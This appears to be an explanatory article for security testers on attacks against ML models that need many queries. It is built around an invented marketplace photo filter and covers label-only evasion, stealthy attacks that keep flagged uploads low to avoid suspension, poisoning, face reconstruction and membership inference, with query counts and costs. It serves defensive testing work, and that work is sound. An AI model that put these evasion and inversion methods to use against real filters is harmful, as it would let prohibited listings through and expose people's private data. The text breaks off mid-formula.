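# Designing security tests for machine learning systems that face slow, many-query attacks

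## How does an attack made of many queries differ from a single exploit?

A machine learning system makes decisions with a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a developer. Companies use such models to catch malware, filter harmful content and answer customers' questions, and they commission security tests to find weaknesses before attackers do. In many known attacks on models, the attacker sends an input, reads the answer, adjusts the next input and repeats the process, sometimes for thousands of rounds. A security test covers an agreed part of the system for a fixed number of days, so it may end long before a patient attacker would give up.

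A *query* is one input sent to a deployed model, together with the model's answer. A *multi-query attack* needs many interactions with a system, either queries to the model or contributions to its training data. A *one-shot exploit* works in a single execution against a known flaw once it has been prepared.

React2Shell is a one-shot exploit. It targets a flaw that Meta disclosed on 3 December 2025 in React, a very popular library for building web applications. According to the security company Rapid7, the flaw lets a remote attacker without an account run arbitrary code on an affected server, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.0. React receives data in chunks that refer to one another. While it resolves those references, a malicious chunk can overwrite built-in functions and reach the part of JavaScript that turns text into running code. Hack The Box, a company that trains security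 testers, notes that one crafted web request is enough. The same request will keep working until the server is patched, and a tester who sends it knows almost at once whether the server is vulnerable.

Attacks on the model itself take several forms. An *adversarial example* is an input that the attacker has altered so that the model misjudges it but it still serves the attacker's purpose. In *model extraction*, the attacker builds a working copy of the model from its answers. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, points out that such a copy makes all the other attacks easier. In *membership inference*, the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Lohn gives the example of a company that diagnoses patients from a questionnaire. Even if the company deletes its patient records after training, the model may still reveal facts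 about those patients. *Model inversion* reconstructs features of the training data, or of private inputs, from the outputs. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants records in the training data to change the model's behaviour.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. Those with *white-box access* see the model's code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while those with *black-box access* see only inputs and outputs.

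### A marketplace that screens photographs

The running example is an invented online marketplace where sellers upload photographs for their listings. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) screens each photograph for prohibited goods and returns only "allowed" or "blocked", with no score or reason. Each account may upload 200 photographs a day, but after 20 blocks in a day it can upload nothing more until the next day. Every month the marketplace retrains the model on past uploads and the labels its human moderators gave them.

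The attacker is a seller who wants to list a prohibited item and has only black-box access. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studies a very similar case, in which attackers see only the model's decision and the platform logs queries and can throttle or suspend an account. One of the paper's targets was a commercial detector of images unsuitable for the workplace.

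### What one answer is worth

A single React2Shell request is enough for the attack to succeed. The marketplace's classifier answers the seller with one of two words, which carries at most one bit of information on average. If the seller expects "blocked" with probability p, the answer carries an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is one bit when p is one half and falls towards zero as the answer becomes easier to guess.

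Suppose the seller has two versions of a photograph: the original, which the classifier blocks, and one so heavily altered that the classifier allows it but no buyer could make out the item. Suppose also that the classifier's answer changes only once between them. The seller wants to locate that point, which lies on the model's decision boundary, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two versions. This takes ten queries if each one halves the interval, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Those ten queries locate the boundary along only one direction of change in one photograph. Most attacks of this family then change the direction slightly, check whether the boundary is nearer to the original that way, and repeat until the allowed version looks enough like the original.

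Some queries are also riskier for the seller than others. A *flagged query* is one that the system blocks, records as suspicious or counts against the account that sent it. About half of the ten halving queries come back "blocked", so the seller learns roughly two bits per flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues give the same average for the single checks that many attacks use to test a new direction. A more patient seller can have fewer queries flagged by starting from the heavily altered end and moving towards the original in steps of a thousandth until one "blocked" answer marks the boundary. This takes some 500 queries on average, but only one is flagged. The eggs in the paper's title come from a puzzle with the same structure, which asks for the highest storey from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs are available to break.

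Under the marketplace's rules, a compromise works better than either halving or the slow scan. The seller takes large steps until the first block, then small steps from the last allowed point until the second. Each measurement needs about 32 uploads and two blocks, so the seller can make six a day. Halving uses five blocks per measurement, which allows four a day, and the slow scan takes two and a half days for one. A tester needs to know both the limit on blocked uploads and the limit on all uploads, because they affect an attack differently.

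### Success as a matter of degree

A good report on a conventional weakness lists the vulnerable condition, the attack steps and the resulting system state, so that the defender can repeat the attack and later confirm the repair. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes this reproducibility as a strength of established practice. It adds that the evidence for AI systems may be probabilistic, in which case the report has to state a success rate or the conditions under which the result recurs.

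A single successful attack can be hard to score. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, observe that success in testing AI is often not binary, because an attacker may only reduce a model's confidence or accuracy. If an attack lowers accuracy by 10 per cent, testers must still decide whether that matters in the system's actual use. On the marketplace, a seller who gets three prohibited photographs out of fifty past the filter has three illegal listings, which may be all the seller wanted. A photograph that passes but is too blurred to sell anything is no use to the seller. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated budget and scoring rule. Testers should report the *query budget*, the number of queries an attacker or tester may make, alongside the rate because an attack that rarely works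 within 100 queries may work most of the time within 5,000.

Harguess and Ward's contrast between the deterministic failures of traditional systems and the non-deterministic failures of AI is too broad as a general rule. A classifier with fixed weights will normally give the same photograph the same answer every time. Results can still vary between attacks on it, because the attack tries random alterations and some photographs lie nearer the classifier's decision boundary than others. A language model that samples its words can also respond differently to the same prompt from run to run. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from an open community for software security, accordingly tells testers to run a test several times and, for language models, to report how often an attack reproduces instead of a single pass or fail.

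### The trail and the clock

A one-shot exploit may leave one line in a server's log, and by the time anyone reads it the attacker may control the server. The seller leaves hundreds of near-identical photographs, many of them blocked. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks against a standard image classifier, half or more of the queries came back with the very label that the attacker was trying to escape. They propose to measure the cost of an attack as

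cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty).

Submitting a query takes very little effort on many platforms. Facebook, for example, lets a user upload 1,000 images to an album at once. A flagged query sets the attacker back much more, because it can lead to a suspended account. Attackers can buy new accounts, so suspension makes an attack more expensive without ruling it out.

The final query in such an attack is hard to spot on its own. A successful adversarial example is by definition an input that the classifier does not flag, so a filter that judges each photograph alone has no basis for stopping it. *Stateful detection*, which compares a query with earlier ones, could pick out the final upload by its resemblance to the four hundred before it. The defender therefore has a chance to catch the attack that a one-shot exploit hardly offers, and the tester can measure detection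 as well. Harguess and Ward describe a similar exercise in which one team queries a model repeatedly to reconstruct its training data, while the other tries to catch the probing with rate limits and logs.

How long the queries take depends on the target as much as on the attack. At one query a second, 1,000 queries take under 17 minutes. On the marketplace, if half of the uploads are blocked, the account reaches its twentieth block after about 40 uploads, and 1,000 queries take 25 days. If fewer than one in ten are blocked, the daily limit of 200 uploads applies instead, and 1,000 queries take five days. Additional accounts shorten both figures. A claim that an attack "takes weeks" is incomplete without the rate at which the target accepts queries and the number of accounts the attacker holds.

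### Preparation and execution

Conventional exploits can also take weeks to develop. A 2017 RAND study examined about 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, according to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*; 71 per cent were ready within 30 days, and the slowest took two and a half years. These figures are a poor guide to how fast people write exploits now, but they show that total effort does not separate the two kinds of attack, since 22 days of exploit writing is longer than five days of uploads.

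An attack made of many queries differs from a single exploit in where the attacker prepares it. The author of an exploit can usually work on a private copy of the software, as fast as the hardware allows, without its users noticing. A tester can often skip this stage and run a published exploit. The seller has no copy of the classifier, so every trial goes through the marketplace's own upload page, counts against its limits and leaves a record there. The seller therefore prepares and carries out the attack at the same time, on the defender's system.

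Attackers can sometimes develop an attack offline on a *surrogate model*, which stands in for the target. Harguess and Ward describe red teams that train one from public data and open-source tools to refine an attack without alerting the defenders. If the surrogate resembles the target closely enough, the attack on the real system may need only a few queries. The product of a long search can also behave like a single exploit. Once the seller has found an alteration that passes, the same file should pass every time until the marketplace changes its model. Retraining may fix that flaw, but Lohn warns that developers often cannot patch a model as they would traditional software, and that even well-trained models have a seemingly endless supply of such flaws.

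### Why poisoning is slow

Most multi-query attacks are slow because the attacker needs many answers, but a poisoner may need none and still have to wait, because planted records do nothing until the model trains on them. In Lohn's example, an attacker worries that a machine-learning antivirus program will recognise a piece of malware, so they first distribute harmless code with similar characteristics. The program learns that such code is safe and then lets the malware through. The harmless code has no effect on the model if the developer froze it before deployment.

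On the marketplace, the seller could upload many innocent photographs with an unusual patterned backdrop. The moderators would correctly label them harmless, and the next monthly training run might teach the classifier to treat the backdrop as a sign of a harmless listing. Buying more accounts would let the seller plant more photographs, but it would not bring the training date forward. A ten-day test that begins the day after a training run will end before the planted photographs can affect the classifier, unless the testers can start a training run themselves.

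### The kinds of assessment, and a common teaching

An *engagement* is one commissioned security assessment, from planning to report. Its *rules of engagement* are the written agreement on what the testers may do, to what, when and with what limits. A *vulnerability assessment* looks broadly for known weaknesses, mostly with automated tools, and does not usually exploit them. A *penetration test* finds and exploits weaknesses within a defined scope and a limited time. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, lists time, resources and skills among the constraints on such a test. A *red-team exercise* imitates a real adversary pursuing a goal. It is usually covert and also tests detection and response. NIST describes it as an extension of penetration testing that is closer to real-world conditions and may include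 attempts to deceive staff.

Courses for security testers commonly teach that machine learning systems need a red team. The instructor vautia gives two reasons in *Introduction to Red Teaming AI*, a Hack The Box course. The first is that "many advanced attack techniques require more time than a typical penetration test would allow". The second is that weaknesses often arise where a system's components interact, and the scope of a penetration test may accidentally leave out a component or an interaction, so testers cannot find the weaknesses there. On the marketplace, a test that covers only the classifier would miss the poisoning route, which runs through the moderators' labels and the monthly training job.

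The argument about scope is a sound warning, but it applies to ordinary software too. According to NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing*, most penetration tests already look for combinations of weaknesses on one or more systems, and a client can include the meeting points in the scope of either kind of engagement. The argument about time is harder to assess because the sentence names neither the techniques nor the length of a typical test. According to the course, red-team assessments last weeks to months, which is ample time for the seller's 1,000 queries. The queries would also fit into a one-week penetration test if few were blocked, or into a single morning if the marketplace lifted its limits for the testers. Whether the teaching holds for a given attack depends first on how many queries it needs.

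## How many queries does it take to make a classifier err?

In published attacks, making a classifier err on a single image takes anywhere from zero to more than 100,000 queries. The number depends on what the target returns, which error the attacker needs, how much the image may change, and how much of the work the attacker can do on other models.

Attacks by query take many queries because images are large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A small change can flip the classifier's decision if it raises and lowers the right values. An attacker with white-box access can use a single calculation to get the *gradient*, which lists how fast the model's score changes with each value. An attacker with black-box access has to estimate the gradient from the answers to queries.

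### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some services return a score with each label, such as "dog, 0.83". The attacker can then raise one value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ [s(x + h eᵢ) − s(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here x is the image, s is its score for the correct label, eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is the size of the change. A full estimate takes two queries per value, or 301,056 in all, which is three and a half days at one query a second. The estimate holds only near the starting image, and the gradient changes after each step of the attack.

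An attacker needs far fewer queries if they change all the values at once in a random direction. Two queries give the rate at which the score changes along that direction. The attacker repeats this for n directions, weights each direction by its rate and adds them up. If the directions are at right angles, the sum captures on average n/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of values, so its cosine with the true gradient is about √(n/d). With 1,505 directions, a hundredth of d, the cosine is 0.1. A step along this rough estimate changes the score about a tenth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes 3,010 queries instead of 301,056.

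Structured search reduces the number of queries further. Neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same way, so the attacker can search over blocks or shapes instead of single values. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin coloured rectangles over a photograph, each defined by a few numbers for its position, angle, length, width and colour. The attack tries 25 random rectangles at a time and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. Once the rectangles cover roughly the permitted area, it replaces them one by one wherever a replacement works better.

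The test used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The attack could make up to 10,000 queries per photograph and paint on about 2 per cent of its area. Against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it produced a wrong label for 98.4 per cent of the photographs and used 796 queries on average. The average was 176 on VGG-16 and 1,131 on ViT-B/16, two other classifiers. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, success on ResNet-50 fell to 43 per cent and the average rose to 7,544 queries. These averages count every failure as 10,000 queries. For successful attacks on ResNet-50 alone, they work out at about 650 queries for any wrong label and 4,300 for a particular one.

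### Finding the boundary from labels alone

The marketplace returns no score, so its seller must use a different method. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, set out the procedure that most label-only attacks follow:

1. The attacker starts from an altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and halves the distance to the original until the image sits almost on the decision boundary.
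2. From that point the attacker makes many small random changes u₁, …, uₙ and submits each result. An answer counts as φ = +1 if the classifier still errs and as φ = −1 if it returns to the correct label.
3. The average (1/n) Σ φᵢuᵢ points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region where the classifier errs.
4. The attacker uses this direction to choose a better path towards the original image, finds the boundary along it, and starts again from there.

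Suppose the seller tries 100 random changes in each round and needs another ten queries to find the boundary. Twenty rounds take 2,200 queries. If the classifier blocks half of those queries, one account that gets 20 blocks a day needs 55 days to finish.

An attack can succeed with only a crude estimate of the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attacks had success rates above 70 per cent when the attacker recovered only the signs of the largest 20 to 30 per cent of the gradient's entries. Each sign shows whether to raise or lower the corresponding input value.

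### A short history of falling counts

Teaching material still cites older query counts, which reflect the state of the art several years ago. In 2017, an attack called ZOO estimated gradients from scores by changing individual pixel values. The Boundary Attack, from about the same time, needed only labels and moved along the decision boundary in random steps. According to Salmani and colleagues, it took more than 100,000 queries to find a minimal change to an ImageNet photograph, and later attacks cut that number by one to three orders of magnitude. HopSkipJump (2020) replaced the random walk with the averaged estimate described above. Square Attack, from the same year, used scores again, but not gradients. It tried random coloured squares and kept those that helped.

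Liu and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with their own attack on 200 ImageNet photographs, allowing each colour value to change by at most 5 per cent of its range. Within 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5 per cent of the photographs, while their attack fooled it on 97.5 per cent. The gap probably overstates the new attack's advantage somewhat, since researchers who invent an attack usually choose the test conditions and run the rival attacks themselves. HopSkipJump barely improved with 5,000 queries, so the 1,000-query limit does not explain its low success rate in this setting.

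### Ten to twenty queries against commercial services

The attack by Liu and colleagues needs only labels, and most of its advantage comes from its starting point. It measures how strongly the photograph varies at different levels of detail, draws a noise pattern with the same profile, and keeps only the sign of each entry. The signs determine whether each value is raised or lowered, all by the same amount. Producing this pattern takes no queries. On ResNet-50 it reached the decision boundary at an average change of 7.8 per cent of the colour range, compared with 36 per cent for ordinary random noise. The attack then reverses the signs in whole groups of pixels and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer. Treating each run of equal signs as a unit leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 units to search instead of about 150,000 values.

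The paper reports that the attack needed "merely 10-20" queries against four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With changes of up to 5 per cent, the version that adapts to each image succeeded on 100 per cent of the photographs on Imagga and Google, 90 per cent on Baidu and 75 per cent on Tencent, averaging 19 or 20 queries on every service. With changes of up to 10 per cent, it succeeded on at least 97 per cent and averaged 16 queries. A version with fixed settings often needed fewer queries, but at the 5 per cent limit it averaged 23 on Google's service and 38 on Imagga's. If the services resemble ResNet-50, the starting pattern alone will often be enough at the 10 per cent limit. Much of the remaining query count comes from choosing the best pattern for an image, which takes about 15 queries.

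These averages leave out failed attacks, so they depend heavily on when the attacker gives up. On ResNet-50, the same attack averaged 23 queries when the limit was 50, and 180 when the limit was 5,000. The average rose because the higher limit let the attack succeed on the harder photographs, which raised the success rate from 55 to 100 per cent and brought those photographs into the average. On a stronger model of the CLIP family, which learns from images and their captions, the attack succeeded on every photograph within a limit of 40,000 queries. The median was 103 queries and the mean 1,555. A tester with 100 queries per photograph would have recorded a success rate of 50 per cent.

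The attacker's goal was also easy, because any wrong label counted and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds that a classifier can confuse. The marketplace's seller needs a specific error that changes "blocked" to "allowed". The target's training matters as well. On a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the adaptive version succeeded on 48.5 per cent of photographs within 1,000 queries. The figure of 10 to 20 is therefore good evidence that some deployed services can be fooled with very few queries, but it is not an estimate for an untested classifier.

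### Moving the work offline

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model, where they can compute gradients directly and adjust the image over hundreds of steps without querying the target. They then submit the finished image to the target, hoping it makes the same mistake as the surrogate. The attack works when the two models rely on similar features of an image, and attackers usually combine several surrogates so that the result does not depend on the peculiarities of any one model. Surrogates also appeal to testers who are short of time, because the work happens offline.

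Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, combined transfer with a modest number of queries to attack three commercial multimodal models, which accept both text and images and can describe images. Their two-stage attack, VISTA, alters a picture so that the model describes a different one. In one example, the model describes a picture of a panda as a dog.

The attacker first asks the target to describe the original picture. The attacker then covers one small square of the picture with grey and asks three questions: a neutral one, one that tests whether the model sees the intended false content, and one that encourages the model to see it. The attacker repeats this for 40 squares, which takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries in total and produces a map of the regions on which the model's description depends. The second stage runs entirely on eight open surrogate models.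 It pushes the picture towards the false content in up to 300 steps, with the largest changes in the regions identified on the map.

The VISTA experiments used 100 pairs of pictures and allowed each colour value to change by at most 16 of its 255 levels. Of the two versions tested, VISTA-Victim queries the target, while VISTA-Proxy queries an open model on the attacker's own machine. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for both versions and three earlier methods.

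| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, query version | 121 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AttackVLM, query version | 800 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 61 | 90 | 79 | 59 |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| VISTA-Victim | 361 | 96 | 87 | 71 |

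With the same 121 queries, VISTA-Victim succeeded on most pictures and AttackVLM on almost none. AttackVLM uses its queries to test changes to the picture and estimate which way to adjust it. By the formula for random directions, even 121 directions among 150,528 values give a cosine of only about 0.03. VISTA uses its queries for the easier task of finding which of 40 squares matter, and leaves the fine adjustment to the surrogates. However, the comparison equalises only the queries. AttackVLM used one surrogate and VISTA eight, and M-Attack, which also used several, reached 96 per cent on GPT-5 without any queries.

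The queries seem to have added little. VISTA-Victim beat VISTA-Proxy by four to six percentage points, and with 100 pairs the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain came from the map, whichever model supplied it. Without the map, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 70 to 19 per cent. Queries beyond 121 brought almost no further gain.

The 121 queries cost $0.154 per picture on GPT-5, $0.207 on Gemini-3.5-Flash and $0.213 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Allowing for failures, each success cost about $0.16, $0.24 and $0.30 respectively. Attacking all 100 pairs would cost between $15 and $21 per target in fees. The computing takes longer than the queries, at about nine minutes per picture, or 15 hours for all 100. A tester could repeat the experiment on one target within two working days.

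All these rates depend on what counts as a success. An automatic judge compared the target's description of the altered picture with its description of the intended one, and a similarity of 0.3 or more counted as a success. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates for VISTA-Victim fall from 97, 85 and 70 per cent to 69, 59 and 31. At 0.8 they are 28, 29 and 7. The lenient threshold has some support, because three people who judged 300 results from VISTA-Proxy agreed with the automatic verdict in 93.7 per cent of cases. The 0.3 threshold suits an attacker who wants the model to report roughly what was intended, but one who needs it to report specific details should expect rates closer to the stricter figures.

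A fixed query budget gives equally uneven results in ordinary image classification. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) gave several attacks at most 100 queries for each of 1,000 images. MCGAttack, an older method that learns from surrogate models in advance, fooled ResNet-50 on 83 per cent of the images, and its successful attacks took about four queries on average. It fooled MambaVision, a classifier with a newer design, on 21 per cent, perhaps because its surrogates were a poorer guide to that design. The paper's own attack uses a local image editor to change the background, the weather or an object's material, and chooses among the edits using the target's scores. It had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers in the study. A limit of 100 queries per image therefore defines very little about a test unless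 the attack and the surrogates are also specified.

### When blocked queries cost more than allowed ones

Most of these studies count all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues, by contrast, designed "stealthy" attacks that trigger as few flags as possible. Salmani and colleagues argue that this overcorrects. On the social network X, for example, an account may post 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after roughly five to ten violations. If the limit is ten, an ordinary label-only attack, with half its queries flagged, would lose an account after about 20 posts. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump avoids that, but it makes around a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flags would get ten accounts suspended, while the million posts would require about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one whenever the last reached its daily limit. An attacker who prefers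 to wait could use a single account for more than a year.

The paper counts each flagged query as c allowed queries and minimises the total. When searching for the boundary, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the allowed end of the remaining interval, instead of the midpoint. If c is 1, this is ordinary halving. As c grows without limit, it becomes the slow scan in tiny steps. At c = 1,000, the total for halving was about 2.5 times that for the new search. When estimating the boundary's direction, the attacker moves the centre of the random changes a little way into the allowed region, so that fewer of them are flagged, and gives more weight in the calculation to those that are. The paper reports improvements of up to 40 per cent over earlier attacks in some settings.

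The marketplace allows 200 uploads and 20 blocks a day, so a block counts for about ten uploads. With c = 10, the seller tests a point one-eleventh of the way along each time. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth then takes about 20 uploads and between two and three blocks, which allows eight measurements a day. Taking large steps and then small ones allowed six, and halving allowed four. The seller gains this just by knowing the platform's two limits. A tester should therefore record blocked and allowed queries separately.

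### What the experiments leave out

A platform may compress, resize or smooth an upload before the model sees it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the effect of such processing on 50 altered pictures with GPT-5. The attack success rate was 94 per cent without processing and between 90 and 96 per cent after JPEG compression or resizing. Smoothing reduced it further, to 64 per cent with a median filter and 56 per cent with averaging of neighbouring pixels. They processed the pictures only after the attack had produced them, so the results do not show how well an attacker who had prepared for smoothing would do. Processing is less of a problem for attacks that query a live service throughout, as in the commercial tests by Liu and colleagues, because the answers already reflect the service's processing.

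A hundred altered pictures were also uploaded by hand through the three models' public web pages, and 92 per cent worked. The same method averaged 79 per cent in the main experiment, so the hundred pictures may not have been a typical sample.

These studies usually measure stealth by a numerical limit on the change to each pixel. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved that limit from 16 levels to 8, the attack's success rate fell from 97 to 82 per cent on GPT-5, from 85 to 46 on Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 70 to 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The limit does not measure whether a moderator would notice the alteration or a buyer would still want the item. The rectangles used by Gupta and colleagues are plainly visible. The studies pay even less attention to the trail of queries. Apart from one trial of a stateful detector by Liu and colleagues, the attacks ran without anyone trying to stop them.

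In all these experiments, the altered file went straight to the model. Gupta and colleagues state that they do not assume anyone could reproduce their marks on a real object. This limit matters little for the marketplace, which accepts files, but it matters a lot for a face scanner or checkout camera, where the attacker has to print or build each attempt and present it under changing light and angles. Even 20 queries could take an afternoon.

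Finally, researchers count how many images in a fixed set they can alter to fool the classifier, while a real attacker often needs only one and can choose it. With its best fixed settings, the attack by Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 within five queries on 20.5 per cent of photographs. An attacker who spent five queries on each of ten equally suitable photographs, 50 queries in total, would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. This assumes that the results for the ten photographs are independent, which they probably would not be if all ten showed the same object. A tester can allow for the attacker's choice of image by photographing the prohibited item in several settings and reporting the fewest queries needed for a success as well as the average.

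## How many queries does it take to recover training data or copy a model?

Attacks take anywhere from one query to more than 12 million. One query can be enough to judge whether a given record was in a model's training data, while one published method for reconstructing faces from labels needs millions. Much of this range comes from differences between four easily confused goals: model inversion, membership inference, model extraction and *verbatim extraction*, which makes a language model print passages of its training text.

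The harm from each attack depends on the system. Inverting the marketplace's classifier would yield a generic picture of prohibited goods, which isn't secret. A copy of the classifier would be far more useful to the seller, who could test altered photographs on it instead of on the marketplace's system.

### Reconstructing a face from scores

Inversion began as a search for the input that a model scores highest. *Robust Privacy* (2026), a paper on defences, traces the method to Fredrikson and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that an attacker with black-box access could recover recognisable faces from confidence scores. The attacker picks a name, submits an image, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the score for that name rises.

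Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the inversion attack on a small signature-recognition model. The script started from a known signature and moved black pixels to bring the image closer to the target's signature. A pixel could move only to a place beside another black pixel, because an unconstrained search tends to produce noise. The result was noisy but reasonably recognisable. Anley stresses that inversion yields a composite of a class, not a training record.

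Noise is a bigger problem with deep networks, which give high scores to many images that look like nothing at all. Attackers now restrict the search with a *generator*, a model that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic face. They train one on public photographs, or download one, and look for the z that maximises

s_c(G(z)),

where G(z) is the generated face and s_c is the target model's score for person c. The search then covers perhaps 512 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values, and nearly every candidate looks like a face.

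Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, reduced the number of queries by doing part of the search offline. Their attack, SMILE, has three steps:

1. The attacker submits 2,500 generated faces to the target and records the scores for every person in its list.
2. The attacker trains the last layers of a downloaded face-recognition model to reproduce those scores, then inverts this surrogate with gradients. This takes no queries.
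3. Starting from the resulting face, the attacker spends 1,000 queries on the target and keeps the changes that raise the real score.

The same first 2,500 queries work for every person, so each additional face takes only 1,000 more. Commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per call, according to Li and colleagues. At $0.001 per call, the fees are $3.50 for one person and about $53 for fifty.

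In these experiments, an attack succeeds if a separate classifier, trained on the same people, correctly identifies the person in the reconstructed face. Against a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, a large face dataset, SMILE succeeded for between 39 and 74 per cent of the targeted people, depending on the surrogate and the generator. A white-box attack on the same model succeeded for at least 98 per cent. On models trained to resist inversion, SMILE succeeded for between 6 and 31 per cent, and the white-box attack for between 35 and 94 per cent. A model that does well in a black-box test can therefore still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who obtains its weights.

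### Why labels cost more

If the interface returns only a name, the attacker has no score to track. Faces well inside one person's region all get the same name, so most answers are predictable and give the attacker almost no information. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack, BREP-MI, that solves this by looking for the edge of the region. The attacker starts with a generated face that already gets the right name and submits 32 variations, all equally far from it in the generator's space. The variations that get a different name show where the boundary is close, and the attacker moves the face away from them. Once all 32 keep the right name, the attacker increases the distance between the face and its variations by 30 per cent and repeats the process. The face farthest from the boundary should be the most typical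 of the person.

The attack succeeded for 76 per cent of 300 people on one model. The paper reports 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, but Nguyen, Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted about 18 million queries when they ran the attack in the same setting (*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, 2023). That is 60,000 per person if they also attacked 300 people. The stopping rule probably explains most of the gap. The attack stops only after 1,000 rounds without progress, which takes 32,000 queries at 32 per round. An attacker has no photograph of the target for comparison, so they cannot tell that the attack has already produced its best face.

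Nguyen and colleagues also built their own attack, LOKT, which uses the target's labels to train a generator and surrogates, and then inverts the surrogates offline. Its success rate was up to 94 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for BREP-MI. Building the surrogates took 12.7 million queries and inverting them took none, so the total is the same for one person as for fifty. The table gives approximate counts, with fees calculated at $0.001 per query.

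| Attack | Answers used | Queries for one person | Queries for fifty people | Fees for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBMI | scores | 80,000 | 4,000,000 | $80 |
| Mirror, black-box version | scores | 120,000 | 1,100,000 | $120 |
| SMILE | scores | 3,500 | 52,500 | $3.50 |
| BREP-MI | labels | 60,000 | 3,000,000 | $60 |
| LOKT | labels | 12,700,000 | 12,700,000 | $12,700 |

The comparison is rough because most of the label-only experiments used images of 64 by 64 pixels and models covering at most 1,000 people, while SMILE used larger images and models covering several thousand. Even so, hiding the scores seems to increase the number of queries an attacker needs much more than it lowers the chance of success.

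### Training a model to run backwards

Attackers can also train an *inverse model*, which takes a list of scores and returns an image. They submit public photographs to the target, record the scores, and train the inverse model to rebuild each photograph from its scores. Each photograph takes one query, and no query depends on an earlier answer. To produce an image of one person, they give the inverse model a score of 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else.

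In the comparison by Kahla and colleagues, an inverse model never succeeded for more than 4 per cent of people. The method is better suited to cases where an attacker has obtained the scores that a service computed for someone's private photograph, from which an inverse model may recover something of that photograph. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, extended the method to services that return only labels. They use the target's error rate to estimate how far records lie from the decision boundary, convert the distances into substitute scores, and train the inverse model on those scores.

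### When a low success rate means a weak attack

All these success rates depend heavily on the attack's settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, took a standard white-box attack, replaced its loss function and made its steps ten times larger. On a face-recognition model protected by the NegLS defence, the success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. With another defence, Trap-MID, it rose from 40.1 to 87.3 per cent. Both defences had looked strong largely because the usual attack was badly tuned for them.

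The classifier that scores the results matters just as much. Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructed faces with two classifiers, one of them trained on adversarial examples. The success rate was 43.0 per cent with the ordinary classifier and 90.1 per cent with the adversarially trained one. A classifier can also overstate success. Li and colleagues found that some of RLBMI's successes were badly distorted images that had fooled the scoring classifier. A tester should use more than one classifier and also show the images to people.

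### Membership inference and the cost of false alarms

Membership inference takes few queries because the attacker already has the record. Models tend to be more confident about records from their training data, so one query per record can be enough if the interface returns scores. If it returns only labels, the attacker can measure how far the record lies from the decision boundary. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi) recommends this method to red teams. Each direction the attacker searches from the record takes about ten queries, for a total of dozens or hundreds per record.

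High confidence alone proves little, because some records are easy for any model. The attacker therefore trains *reference models*, also called shadow models, on similar data, some with the record and some without. Suppose the target gives a record's correct label a probability of 0.95. If reference models trained without the record give about 0.94, the target's answer is no evidence of membership. If the target gives another record 0.80 and those reference models give about 0.40, membership is likely. The attacker compares

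Λ = P(score | record in the training data) / P(score | record not in the training data),

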